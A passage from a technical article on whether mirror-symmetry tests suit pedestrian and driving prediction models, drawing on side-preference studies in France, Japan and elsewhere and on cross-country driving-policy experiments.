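The team reconstructed 90, 148 and 123 trajectories from the three tasks. To isolate the effect of the second person, they subtracted what a lone walker would have done, including keeping away from walls, from each walker's changes of speed and direction. Walkers kept their speed and adjusted their direction if the other person was more than 25 centimetres to one side, but slowed down and had to choose a side if the other person was straight ahead.

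Walkers had a slight preference for passing a standing person on the right. When both people were walking, the preference was significantly stronger.

A preference for one side can become stronger when both people are walking. Suppose each person steps to the right with probability 0.6. Then 60% of walkers pass a standing person on the right. Two walkers get past each other only if both step right (36% of the time) or both step left (16%). In the other 48% of cases, they block each other and have to choose again. If they keep choosing with the same probabilities until they get past, 36/(36 + 16) = 69% of pairs pass on the right. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted a more detailed model, which slightly shifts the angle at which a walker reacts to the other person. It reproduced both the slight preference around a standing person and the stronger one between two walkers.

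The team also filmed a pedestrian street in Bordeaux from above for 30 minutes and tracked 2,670 people. The two directions of traffic separated very clearly into two lanes, one on each side of the street. Simulated crowds with the preference from the corridor formed similar lanes. But simulated walkers spread evenly across the street when they all walked the same way, and almost evenly in two-way traffic when few people were about, so how strongly people favour one side depends on how often they meet.

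### Passing on the left in Osaka

Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density*, found the opposite preference in Japan. They used laser sensors to track people for about six hours in each of three underground corridors between a shopping area and a railway station in Osaka. The corridors had no shops, so people used them only to pass through. People kept mostly to the left in all three.

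People near the middle of a corridor walked faster than those near the walls. Among neighbours walking the same way, the person on the right tended to be faster. This suggests that people overtake on the right, as Japanese drivers do.

The researchers then tried to reproduce these patterns with two existing models of how pedestrians avoid collisions. They ran each model in three versions, the first with no side preference. The second turned the other person's apparent position by a small angle, which made walkers pass oncoming people on the left but also overtake on the left. The third turned the other person's apparent velocity instead, as if each walker expected others to veer to their own left. Walkers in this version passed oncoming people on the left and overtook on the right. The table gives the mismatch between the simulated and observed patterns of density and speed, where lower is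 better.

| Model | No preference | Preference when avoiding | Preference when avoiding and overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical (force depends on distance and relative velocity) | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Collision prediction (force depends on the expected collision) | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

The versions without a preference treat left and right alike, so they would pass a mirror test, but they fit the real corridors worst. In the collision-prediction model, the full preference reduced the mismatch by 46%. Part of the gain over the first version could come from having an extra angle to adjust. However, the third version also fits better than the second, and both have an extra angle.

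### How a convention arises

Moussaïd and colleagues attribute people's preference for the right in one country and the left in another to a coordination problem. Two people who meet head-on pass smoothly if both go to their right or both go to their left. Neither side is better in itself, so the best choice is the side the other person will choose.

If 52% of the people in a town go right, someone who goes right matches an oncoming stranger 52% of the time, and someone who goes left matches 48% of the time. If people gradually adopt whatever works better for them, the share going right rises, which increases the advantage of going right and attracts more people. A town that starts with 48% going right drifts to the left in the same way. An even split is unstable, and chance early on can determine which side becomes the custom. Later generations learn the custom by imitation.

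*Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* expresses the choice as an equation. A walker compares the benefit of passing on the left with that of passing on the right:

ΔU = h + Jm − ε/β.

If ΔU is positive, the walker passes on the left. An outside influence, such as a sign, is represented by h. The oncoming person's expected choice is m, which runs from −1 (certainly right) to +1 (certainly left), and J measures how embarrassing a wrong guess would be. The walker's own leaning is ε, which lies between −1 and 1, and positive values favour the right in this equation. The walker's attentiveness to others is β.

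If there is no sign and strong leanings to either side are more common than weak ones, the outcome depends on βJ. An evenly divided crowd tips to one side when βJ is above about 1.18. By the same equation, an existing convention can survive at slightly lower values, because once everyone expects the left (m = 1), even the most right-leaning walker (ε = 1) goes left if βJ is greater than 1.

The paper also simulates 60 people in a corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, half walking in each direction. Each person watches which side nearby people choose. In one run with βJ = 2, the crowd settled on the left within 10 seconds and formed two stable lanes. Near the threshold, the lanes sometimes swapped sides.

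This model favours neither side when h is zero, but a single crowd can still become completely lopsided. If a tester could mirror the walkers' leanings and expectations along with their positions, the mirrored crowd would behave as the mirror image of the original. But a trajectory file doesn't record expectations, so the tester has to leave them unchanged, and the completeness premise of the argument behind the test fails.

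The evidence for the coordination account is mostly indirect. The account predicts that different regions will settle on different sides, as France and Japan have. Moussaïd and colleagues also cite right-hand pedestrian traffic in parts of Great Britain, where cars keep left, as evidence that walkers don't simply copy drivers. They suggest testing the idea on young children, or in remote, densely populated places without cars. Conventions can also vary within a country. *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* cites newspaper reports that people in Osaka and Tokyo favour opposite sides, which the reports link to where people stand on escalators. But the people Zanlungo and colleagues tracked in Osaka's corridors kept left, as is the general custom in Japan.

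### Turning counterclockwise

People can prefer turning one way even when nobody is coming toward them. *Spontaneous emergence of counterclockwise vortex motion in assemblies of pedestrians* (Echeverría-Huarte, Nicolas and colleagues, 2022) describes a social distancing experiment held in June 2020 at a university in Navarra, Spain. The researchers asked groups of 12, 18 or 24 volunteers to wander around a rectangular enclosure of 11.4 by 6.7 metres, with no destination, while staying 2 metres apart. The crowd as a whole circulated counterclockwise in all six combinations of group size and walking speed. The researchers looked for an asymmetry in the set-up and found none.

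Their explanation in 2022 combined handedness with walls. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that right-handed people turn left 72% of the time when they come to a wall. About 85% of the volunteers were right-handed. If left-handers do the reverse, the expected share of left turns is

0.85 × 0.72 + 0.15 × 0.28 = 0.65.

From the recordings, the researchers estimated that about 60% of people who walked straight at a wall with nobody nearby turned left. (The article has "right" at one point, but its simulation and argument are consistent only with left.) Someone who turns left at a wall then has it on their right and walks counterclockwise around the enclosure.

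A test of the idea used simulated walkers who kept their distance from one another. Without a turning preference, a crowd that was dense enough and lost speed at the walls began to circulate, with clockwise and counterclockwise equally likely. When 60% of the walkers turned left at walls and 40% right, clockwise circulation disappeared.

#### The 2026 experiments

The group has since rejected handedness and walls as the cause. In June 2026, *Nature Communications* published *Individual locomotor bias drives counterclockwise motion in pedestrian crowds*, by Echeverría-Huarte, Feliciani, Shi and colleagues. The Spanish researchers had wondered whether people in a country where walkers keep left would circle the other way, so Feliciani repeated the experiments in Japan. According to Waseda University's *Paper co-authored by Associate Professor FELICIANI Claudio has been published*, people there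 also circled counterclockwise.

ScienceAlert's *Scientists discover a strange global pattern in the way humans walk* reports that the researchers also had 209 people walk alone inside a hexagon of chairs and tables. The walkers showed a modest but statistically significant counterclockwise bias.

| Possible cause | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Handedness | Left-handers also turn counterclockwise |
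| Walls | The bias appears in open spaces too |
| Other people | The bias appears in people walking alone |
| Local walking custom | The direction is the same in Spain and Japan |
| Sex | Men and women share the bias |
| Age | Children and adults share the bias |

Waseda University reports that about 65% of people across these groups prefer to go counterclockwise. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Accidentally Discover That Humans Prefer to Turn Counterclockwise* reports that the effect is slightly stronger in younger people. An unspoken rule also seems unlikely to explain the preference, because in a Spanish survey described in The Brighter Side's *Researchers find a surprising human bias toward counterclockwise motion*, people's expectations leaned slightly clockwise, the opposite of what people did in the experiments.

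The result for left-handers counts most against the 2022 explanation, which predicts that they turn the other way. The simulation is still useful because it shows that a modest majority can set the direction of a whole crowd, wherever their preference comes from. A simple calculation supports this. If 18 people each have a 65% chance of preferring counterclockwise, those who prefer it will outnumber those who prefer clockwise 86% of the time. Those who prefer clockwise will be in the majority 6% of the time, and the rest are ties.

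Nobody yet knows what causes the bias. Feliciani suspects an asymmetry in how the body moves, but the experiments establish only that the bias belongs to individuals. The bias may also be weak outside the laboratory. In a press release from the Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M), the researchers point out that social interactions and surroundings remain central to how crowds move. The volunteers had no destination, unlike someone hurrying to a train, who has to follow the route.

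### How an accurate predictor fails

Suppose two people approach each other along the centre line of a straight, empty corridor with identical walls, and 70% of such pairs pass on the right. Reflecting the scene about the centre line swaps the walls and leaves both people where they were. The follow-up case is therefore identical to the source case, and 70% of pairs still pass on the right. But the mirror relation requires the prediction for the follow-up case to be the source prediction with its sides swapped, which is 70% on the left.

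Let p be the probability that a model gives to passing on the right. The model receives the same input twice, so it returns p both times. The relation requires

p = 1 − p,

which holds only for p = 0.5. The accurate predictor, with p = 0.7, therefore fails, and a predictor that gives each side 50% passes.

Log loss measures what the second predictor gives up. For each encounter, it is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the side the pair actually took. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. The average losses are:

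- accurate predictor: −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats
- 50/50 predictor: −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats

The 50/50 predictor passes the test but therefore does 0.08 nats worse per encounter than the accurate predictor, because the test assumes a symmetry that doesn't hold in this corridor. Over 100 typical encounters, the accurate predictor assigns the recorded outcomes a joint probability about 3,700 times as high as the 50/50 predictor does.

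The next table repeats the calculation for other preferences. Its last column gives roughly how many independent encounters a researcher would need to record for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level.

| Pairs that pass on the right | What the mirror relation demands | Cost of predicting 50/50 | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.005 nats | 780 |
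| 60% | 40% | 0.020 nats | 190 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.082 nats | 50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.193 nats | 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.368 nats | 10 |

The preferences that bias a mirror test most are also the easiest to measure. A tester concerned about a particular corridor can film it and count how often people choose each side.

Best-of-20 scoring would not reveal the loss, because a predictor that picks each side half the time will almost certainly put at least one of its 20 paths on the correct side.

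### Is the bias too small to matter?

One defence of mirror testing is that these biases hardly affect most individual paths. The best support comes from an experiment on people walking alone. *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking* (Thomas, Churches and colleagues, 2017) compared 36 students in Australia with 34 in Switzerland, where traffic keeps to the opposite side. None was left-handed. Each student walked 40 times through an 80-centimetre doorway while carrying a tray with six cups of water, and a camera recorded how far the middle of the neck was from the middle of the doorway.

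On average, the students passed 3.7 millimetres to the right of centre. The Swiss average was 6.4 millimetres and the Australian average was 1.3 millimetres. Only the Swiss average differed significantly from zero, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant overall. The foot a student started with had a clear effect, because the upper body sways from side to side with each step. Thomas and colleagues suggest that driving habits may slightly strengthen or weaken a general drift to the right, but the data are too weak to establish this.

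Mirroring doubles such a deviation. If a model correctly predicts a path 6.4 millimetres to the right of centre in both the original and the mirrored scene, its second prediction is about 13 millimetres from the path the mirror relation requires, which is 6.4 millimetres to the left. That gap is less than half a pixel on a map where one pixel covers 3 centimetres, so any sensible tolerance would allow it.

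Even in the 70/30 corridor, the gap in metres is small. If each person steps 0.3 metres to one side, the left and right paths are 0.6 metres apart when the two people pass. Changing the forecast from 70% right to 70% left moves 40% of the probability by 0.6 metres, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.24 metres. The accurate predictor would therefore pass a test that ignores differences under half a metre, but it would fail a test based only on a z-score if its output hardly varied between runs.

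The reply is weaker when the test concerns encounters. If one test case in ten contains a head-on meeting, the average gap over all cases is only 2.4 centimetres, but all of it comes from the meetings, which matter most to a robot in a corridor. In a 70/30 corridor, a robot that always keeps right will be on the same course as the oncoming person in 30% of meetings, if the person treats it like another walker. A robot that relies on a 50/50 forecast has no basis for choosing a side, and if it picks one at random, the figure rises to 50%. A violation of 0.24 metres can therefore reflect useful knowledge about which side people tend to take.

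The reply also fails in busy two-way traffic, where a small preference for one side in each meeting can determine which side of the street a whole lane uses. A person may then be metres from where the mirrored forecast puts them.

### A mirrored street may exist in another country

A convention and a bodily bias can both make people behave differently in a mirrored scene, but they affect the scope of a test differently. Mirroring a recording from the street in Bordeaux, where people keep right, produces a scene where people keep left, much as they do in the corridors in Osaka. Makers who intend a model for both France and Japan can reasonably expect it to handle this scene. The lanes that have already formed are evidence of the local custom, and if the model infers from them that people keep left, its predictions should be close to mirror images of its predictions for the original recording.

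When two people are on the centre line of an empty corridor, there are no lanes to indicate which side each will take. The correct forecast is a 70% chance of right in Bordeaux and perhaps a 70% chance of left in Osaka, so a model that receives only coordinates can't be accurate in both places. If the model also receives the location, the tester can change it from France to Japan when mirroring the scene. The forecast should then be roughly mirrored too, provided that the two preferences are equally strong.

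The tester can't make such a change for turning. Mirroring a crowd that circles counterclockwise gives one that circles clockwise, and crowds in Spain and Japan don't usually circle that way. The researchers don't claim that their result is a universal law, so a population that usually circles clockwise could exist, but nobody has reported one. If a model predicts that 65% of visitors wandering in a square will turn left, and predicts the same after the tester mirrors the square, it may be right both times.

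The following guide to choosing source cases takes these differences into account.

| Source case | Is the mirror relation reasonable? |
|---|---|
| One person walking towards a clear destination | Yes, since any bias is probably a matter of millimetres |
| Two paths that cross at right angles | Probably, because Zanlungo and colleagues see no clear rule for this situation |
| Two people meeting head-on | Only with a tolerance based on the local preference |
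| One person overtaking another | Doubtful where people overtake on one side, as in Osaka |
| Lanes of people walking in both directions | Yes, if the model should work under either custom |
| People wandering without a destination | No, unless the tolerance allows for a counterclockwise bias |

### Checking side preference with ACME

Replacing the assumed 70% with a measured figure requires recordings made in the same way in several countries. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, present a dataset designed to capture differences between countries. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Germany and Spain drove robots through crowds, and seven of them also filmed pedestrians from above. The overhead recordings last 43.5 hours and contain about 72,100 paths. Software tracked the pedestrians, human checkers corrected its mistakes, and the teams converted the positions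 from pixels to metres.

Marpally and colleagues looked for pairs of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other. They recorded the direction in which one person lay relative to the other's heading when the two were closest. If two people pass on the right, each has the other on their left.

| Country | Open spaces and wide corridors | Narrow corridors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pass on the right | Pass on the right |
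| Germany | Pass on the right (open spaces only) | Not compared |
| Japan and Singapore | Tend to pass on the left | Weaker preference for the left |

The match with driving side holds in all four countries, but with so few countries, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The preference is also weaker in narrow Asian corridors, which indicates that a single figure per country is not enough. Those corridors are crowded, and people there often follow close behind one another, so many of the closest approaches are to the front or back.

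The published comparison combines head-on meetings with pairs in which one person follows or overtakes the other, and apparently with friends walking side by side. Including these other pairs can hide a preference for one side. For example, when one person overtakes another on the right, the slower person is on the faster one's left, and the faster person is on the slower one's right. If a researcher counts both views, overtaking adds equally to the two sides and pulls the result towards 50%.

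With the paths themselves, a tester could make a more direct check:

1. Select pairs who walk in nearly opposite directions and start close to the same line.
2. Count how many pass on the right, separately for each site and type of space.
3. Give the model the moments before each meeting and calculate the share of its predictions that pass on the right.
4. Mirror the meetings and calculate the share again.

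If the recorded share is 70% and the model predicts 70% for both the original and the mirrored meetings, it has learned the local custom. If it predicts 50% for both, it is mirror-symmetric on average but has not learned the custom. If it predicts 70% for the originals and 30% for the mirrored meetings, it may be relying on where people already are, which mirroring reverses. A tester could check this by looking only at pairs who start on the centre line.

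The sites should be analyzed separately because about 81% of the overhead paths come from Singapore and Japan, so a pooled figure would mainly reflect the sites in those two countries. Another 12% come from the United States and 7% from Germany, with none from Spain. Seven of the eight sites are university campuses, and the other is a science museum in Japan, where visitors stop to look at things. Neither kind of place is typical of its country. Marpally and colleagues plan to release the data publicly, but had shared it only with reviewers when they submitted the paper.

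The team also tested five trajectory predictors trained on older pedestrian recordings. The average best-of-20 error of one recent model, MoFlow, rose from 0.21 metres on the older recordings to 0.31 metres on ACME. Its error on ACME was 0.54 metres when the team counted only people who were moving. Unfamiliar passing customs may have contributed to the increase, but the sites also differ in layout, crowding and walking speed.

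### Mirroring the experiment itself

Researchers can also mirror a real layout to find out whether people care about left and right. In *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors*, Ohnishi, Beraldo and Takahashi (2026) did not mirror their corridor, and they explain what this prevents them from concluding. In their study, 35 students rode a robotic wheelchair through a widening corridor and also watched it from outside. The students ranked three paths by comfort: one ran straight along one wall, one turned 14 degrees towards the centre, and one turned 28 degrees towards the other wall.

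Riders and observers both preferred the straight path on average, whether the corridor widened suddenly or gradually. An obvious explanation is that people dislike unnecessary turns, but the students were all Japanese and may have preferred the straight path partly because it stayed on the left, the customary side in Japan. The other two paths moved to the right after the corridor widened.

Ohnishi and colleagues have some reason to doubt that side preference explains the ranking. Only a few of the students' comments mentioned keeping left, and an earlier study found that national driving customs had no significant effect on how observers rated robots that follow walls. Still, the researchers never mirrored the layouts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of side preference from that of the path's shape. In a mirrored corridor, the straight path would stay on the right. If Japanese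 students still ranked it first by the same margin, its shape would explain their choice, while a smaller margin would mean that side preference accounts for part of its lead. The researchers recommend testing mirrored layouts and recruiting people from other cultures.

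## Mirrored roads and the side people drive on

Drivers must by law keep to one side of the road, whereas pedestrians may pass one another on either side. Mirroring a recording from Boston, where traffic keeps right, produces traffic that keeps left, as in Singapore, Japan and Australia. The mirrored scene is plausible for such a country as long as the tester also mirrors everything that directs drivers.

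### What has to change with the road

Suppose a two-lane street runs north to south with its centre line at x = 0. Northbound cars use the lane centred at x = 1.75 metres, and southbound cars use the one at x = −1.75. The reflection x → −x moves a northbound car to −1.75, still heading north. If the tester mirrors the lanes too, the lane at −1.75 is now northbound, and the car is correctly keeping left. If the tester mirrors only the cars, the map still marks that lane as southbound, and the car is driving the wrong way. The outline of the street looks the same in both cases, so the mistake is easy to miss in a picture.

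Signs, signals and stop lines have to move with the lanes they control. Vehicles need mirroring as well if the simulator shows them in detail. A Boston bus has its doors on the right, so in left-hand traffic they would open into the road.

Some traffic rules are not on the map. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping. The mirrored rule would let them turn left, but Singapore and Australia, where people drive on the left, generally allow this only where a sign permits it. So a mirrored Boston, with its rules mirrored too, does not match any real city with left-hand traffic.

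A plain flip of a street photo gets several of these things right without any effort. The traffic changes sides, and so do the steering wheels and the bus doors. Other things go wrong:

- As in any mirrored photo, lettering reads backwards, and turn labels and steering angles are wrong unless the tester reverses them.
- Local markings stay foreign. American roads have a yellow line between opposing directions, where Australian roads normally have a white one.
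- The red lamp of a horizontal traffic light, now on the right, is in the wrong place for the United States but in the usual place for Japan.

### From Singapore to Boston and back

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies on the opposite side of the road from the one they were trained on. A policy is a network that chooses a vehicle's next movement from its speed, its goal, and the vehicles and roads nearby. They trained one policy to imitate drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston and another to do the same with 3,200 from Singapore. They then ran each policy in simulated scenes from the other city, where it controlled every moving vehicle for nine seconds.

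In one Boston scene, the Singapore policy kept left, and a vehicle drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four vehicles had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. The Boston policy made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two approaching vehicles both drifted to their right and collided.

The team then adapted each policy using only the new city's map and rough figures for speed and traffic density. Copies of the policy drove against one another in simulation, with a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept the policy close to what it had learned from human drivers. The reward had no term for driving side. But every vehicle started in a lane, facing the direction of traffic, with its goal further along, so keeping to the old side would often have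 led to a collision or a missed goal.

| Share of vehicles | Boston policy in Singapore: before | After | Singapore policy in Boston: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 42.3% | 92.3% | 36.7% | 86.4% |
| Failed after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed after colliding | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

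Vehicles that both collided and left the road count in both of those rows. Collisions, the most obvious result of driving on the wrong side, account for a small part of the failures. To find out how much of the rest came from the driving side, Wang and colleagues mirrored the maps. They flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept right and ran the unadapted Boston policy there, then flipped the Boston map so that traffic kept left and ran the Singapore policy there. They kept the order of the points in each lane but reversed it for the road edges, presumably because that order marks which side of the edge is road.

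| Policy, not adapted | Reached the goal at home | In the other city | In the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 percentage points the Boston policy had lost, and 1.5 of the 18.8 the Singapore policy had lost. With 800 test scenes per city, gains this small could be partly chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that other differences matter more, such as lane width, junction layout and traffic density. They also moved a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, and adaptation helped about as much as it had between cities that drive on opposite sides.

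I would be wrong to infer from this that the driving side hardly matters.

A vehicle that runs off a narrow Singapore road fails whichever side it was driving on, so other differences between the cities, such as road width, can hide the effect of the driving side. Running the Boston policy in a mirrored Boston would isolate that effect, because nothing else about the city would change.

### A policy that had seen only American roads

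*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. TerraZero is a driving simulator from the company Applied Intuition. Its policies are trained without examples of human driving. They start with random behaviour and improve by driving on real maps among copies of themselves and scripted traffic. In Singapore, a policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism, and one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748.

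Realism measures how closely simulated movements match the range of recorded human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure comes from about 100 scenes, so a gap of 0.001 isn't meaningful. The score is also a weak test of which side of the road a car drives on. It combines speed, acceleration, turning, distance to other objects, collisions and distance to the nearest road edge, but not lane direction. On an empty street, a car 2 metres from the left edge can score as well as one 2 metres from the right edge. Wang and colleagues used a differently weighted version of the score, and their Boston policy got 0.680 in Singapore, only 0.02 below the policy trained there.

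TerraZero's safety results are better evidence. The safety score is the lowest of four sub-scores, one of which measures driving in the correct direction, so good results on the other three cannot make up for driving on the wrong side. Five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore, and only one of them had trained on any left-hand traffic. Since no score can exceed 1, the other four must have averaged at least 0.79.

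#### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies use maps that include the direction of traffic, so having it on the map is not enough. Training must also encourage the policy to use it.

In Boston, a driver can stay on the correct side of the road by keeping to the right half or by using the lane that runs in their direction of travel. The recorded drivers rarely break either rule, so a policy that imitates them can learn the first one and never be corrected. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, the two rules put the driver on opposite sides of the road.

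TerraZero's training favours the second rule. The policy receives the direction of each nearby piece of road relative to its own heading, and it loses reward in proportion to the angle between its heading and the direction of the nearest lane. An untrained policy strays into oncoming lanes and is penalised there immediately.

Training a policy against copies of itself does not seem to be enough. Wang and colleagues also trained their Boston policy this way in Boston, with a reward that ignored lane direction, and it still did much worse in Singapore than the policy adapted to Singapore's map. Wu and colleagues credit their result to random variation in how the vehicles handle, combined with a reward for progress along the road. They report no experiment that removes the lane-direction penalty, so how much it contributed is unknown. TerraZero also drew on far more scenes, about 262,000 from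 the four cities in the dataset that both studies used.

Both studies test the choice of side only weakly. Vehicles start where recorded drivers were, normally already on the correct side, and the scenes last only eight or nine seconds. In Wang and colleagues' Singapore test scenes, an average of 16% of the moving vehicles had to turn. Turns into two-way streets would test driving side better, because the policy has to pick a lane.

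### Flipped American images for Australian roads

Networks that steer directly from camera images have no map showing the direction of a lane. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare such a network for Australia by flipping American images. They trained PilotNet, a fairly simple steering network, in four ways and tested each version on Australian highways. They trained two of the versions further on Australian images from a set of 30,000 frames.

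The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error. The slope shows how the predicted angle changes with the actual one. A perfect network would have a slope of 1, and a negative slope means the network tends to steer the wrong way.

| Training images | Mean squared error | Typical error | Slope | Attention: left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 343.59 | 18.5° | −0.18 | 25% / 42% / 33% |
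| Flipped US | 930.03 | 30.5° | −0.47 | 75% / 21% / 4% |
| US, then Australian | 4.17 | 2.0° | 0.22 | 41% / 48% / 10% |
| Flipped US, then Australian | 3.51 | 1.9° | 0.44 | 53% / 27% / 19% |

Training on Australian images accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error. Flipping the American images beforehand reduced the remaining squared error by 16%, or by 7% in a second network, ResNet. The gain is less than 0.2 degrees. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the gains, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance.

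Flipped images alone gave the worst result, with a clearly negative slope. The corresponding slope for ResNet was also negative (−0.55). Mehraban and colleagues say that backward signs and other reversed features made the predictions random, but random predictions would have a slope near zero.

A failure to reverse the steering angles when flipping the images would better explain the network's negative slope. Suppose an American road bends right and the driver steers 5 degrees to the right. The flipped image shows a left bend. If the recorded angle still points right, the network learns to steer right on left bends. The paper describes flipping the images but does not mention reversing the angles. If the team did not reverse them, reversing the network's outputs would have changed its slope from −0.47 to 0.47, the best of the four.

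If the angles are reversed too, training on flipped images should produce a mirror image of the original American network, apart from random variation. Testing the mirrored network in Australia is then much the same as testing the original network on mirrored Australian roads. A tester can do that without new training by flipping each Australian image, running the original network on it and reversing the angle it outputs.

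The attention figures come from a method that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the steering angle. The researchers divided the image at the lane lines and treated a shift of attention to the left as a sign of adaptation. However, the network with the most attention on the left was also the least accurate. Attention maps can show which parts of the image a network uses, but the tester still has to check whether it steers correctly.

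### Crossing the street in Germany and Japan

Mirroring a German street puts cars on the left, as in Japan, but does not replace its pedestrians with Japanese ones. In *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany*, Sprenger, Hell and colleagues (2023) had 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo cross the same virtual street on foot while wearing headsets. For the Japanese group, they mirrored the street so that cars kept left, and made small changes such as translating the text.

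| Crossing alone, with no zebra crossing | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between cars that people accepted | 5.94 s | 6.11 s |
| Median wait | 10.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Average walking speed on the road | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| People who failed to cross within 60 seconds | 1 | 23 |

The Japanese group waited longer, took slightly larger gaps and then walked faster. Their average age was 36, compared with 25 for the Germans, which could explain some of the difference. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) repeated their analysis of the recordings with participants from the same age range and got similar results.

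Zhang and colleagues trained models on the recordings from one country and tested them on those from the other. The models predict which gap a person will accept, whether they will use a zebra crossing, and what path they will take across the road. The table gives results for people who were not in the training data. The first two rows use neural networks, and the last two use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

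| | Tested in Germany: trained in Germany | Trained in Japan | Tested in Japan: trained in Japan | Trained in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accepted gap | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Correct about the zebra crossing | 93.7% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path error, predicted before the person enters the road | 0.73 m | 0.79 m | 0.85 m | 1.01 m |
| Path error, predicted as the person enters the road | 0.43 m | 0.44 m | 0.47 m | 0.47 m |

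The models transferred well between the two countries, with the largest loss in early predictions of Japanese paths. One reason is that their inputs describe traffic in the "near" and "far" lanes instead of the left and right ones. A mirrored street gives the same inputs, so the driving side can't change the predictions. Another reason is that individuals vary much more than the two countries do. The countries' average gaps differ by 0.17 seconds, while the models are typically wrong by more than a second. Giving a model each person's country did not improve its gap predictions over pooling the data.

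Waiting times are harder to test by mirroring. Suppose a model is trained on data from Germany and Japan and can distinguish left from right, but its inputs don't include the country. It could learn that people wait longer where cars keep left. It would then predict a longer wait on a mirrored German street, which violates the mirror relation. That prediction suits Tokyo, but the training data would not support it in London or Sydney. The violation shows that the model uses the driving side as a clue to the country, and the tester has to decide whether that is acceptable where the system will operate.

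### One driving side or two

Traffic keeps left on a mirrored two-way street if it kept right in the original, so a system licensed only for right-hand traffic is not meant to drive there. A violation in the mirrored scene is therefore little evidence of how safely the system drives where it is licensed. The tester can still mirror scenes to check parts of the system that should not depend on the driving side, such as pedestrian detection.

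A tester who wants mirrored road layouts without left-hand traffic can also reverse every lane. In the street described earlier, the northbound lane moves from 1.75 to −1.75 and becomes southbound, so traffic keeps right again. This works for simple streets, but it turns motorway entrances into exits. The tester would also have to play recorded traffic backwards, which brings the problems of time reversal. Simulating new traffic avoids those problems, but then the original run no longer provides an expected answer.

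Driving-side violations may still be worth investigating in a one-sided system. Roadworks sometimes move traffic to the other half of the road, where a policy that has learned to keep to the right half, whatever the lane directions, could fail. The tester should therefore follow up such a violation with simulated roadworks on the correct side for that country.

A mirrored scene is within the intended use of a system designed for both left-hand and right-hand traffic, such as one in a car that people may drive from France to England. The tester has to change any country setting along with the scene, as with a pedestrian model that receives its location as an input.

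The tester should separately count planned paths that enter the oncoming lane, since an average distance can hide them. Smaller differences may be justified, for example by a different rule about turning on red.

Passing a mirrored test does not show that a system is ready for a country that drives on the other side. A policy that drove perfectly in a mirrored Boston could still run off Singapore's narrower roads, so its makers also need to test it on real maps and recordings from Singapore.

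## Models built or trained to respect a symmetry

A developer who wants a model to treat left and right alike can train it on mirrored copies of the data, design the network so that it has to, or wrap an existing model in a program that mirrors its inputs and outputs. The same methods work for rotation and other transformations. Each method also changes what a metamorphic test can reveal about the model.

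### Training on transformed copies

Training on transformed copies, usually called data augmentation, requires no change to the network. The developer mirrors each scene together with its correct answer, so training penalises a model that handles only one version well. This encourages equivariance but doesn't guarantee it. YNet had been trained on mirrored scenes and still produced many mirror violations when Spieker and colleagues tested it.

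*Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) compares two small networks by counting how often flipping a photo of a face changes the predicted class. The predicted class changed for more than 10% of the photos with an ordinary network, even after training with random flips, but never with a network that had mirror symmetry built in.

Training on a narrow range of changes also gives little protection outside that range. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) reports the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 after training on small photos rotated by random angles.

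| Angles used in training | Upright photos | Rotated photos |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10° either way | 91.0% | 44.9% |
| Any angle | 84.6% | 81.0% |

Training on every angle nearly closed the gap between upright and rotated photos but cost 6 points on the upright ones.

Mirrored copies can be very effective when a task has two mirrored versions. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on 200 demonstrations from one side of a table and tested them on both sides. They mirrored about half of each training batch, including the camera images, the arm's position and its movements. With further measures against visual distractions, one control program put a square nut on a peg in 95% of attempts on the original side and 93% on the mirrored side. On a task with a coffee machine, the same program succeeded in 62% of attempts on the original side and 33% on the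 mirrored side. The robot is not symmetric, so its wrist appears on the wrong side in a mirrored image.

### Building the symmetry into the network

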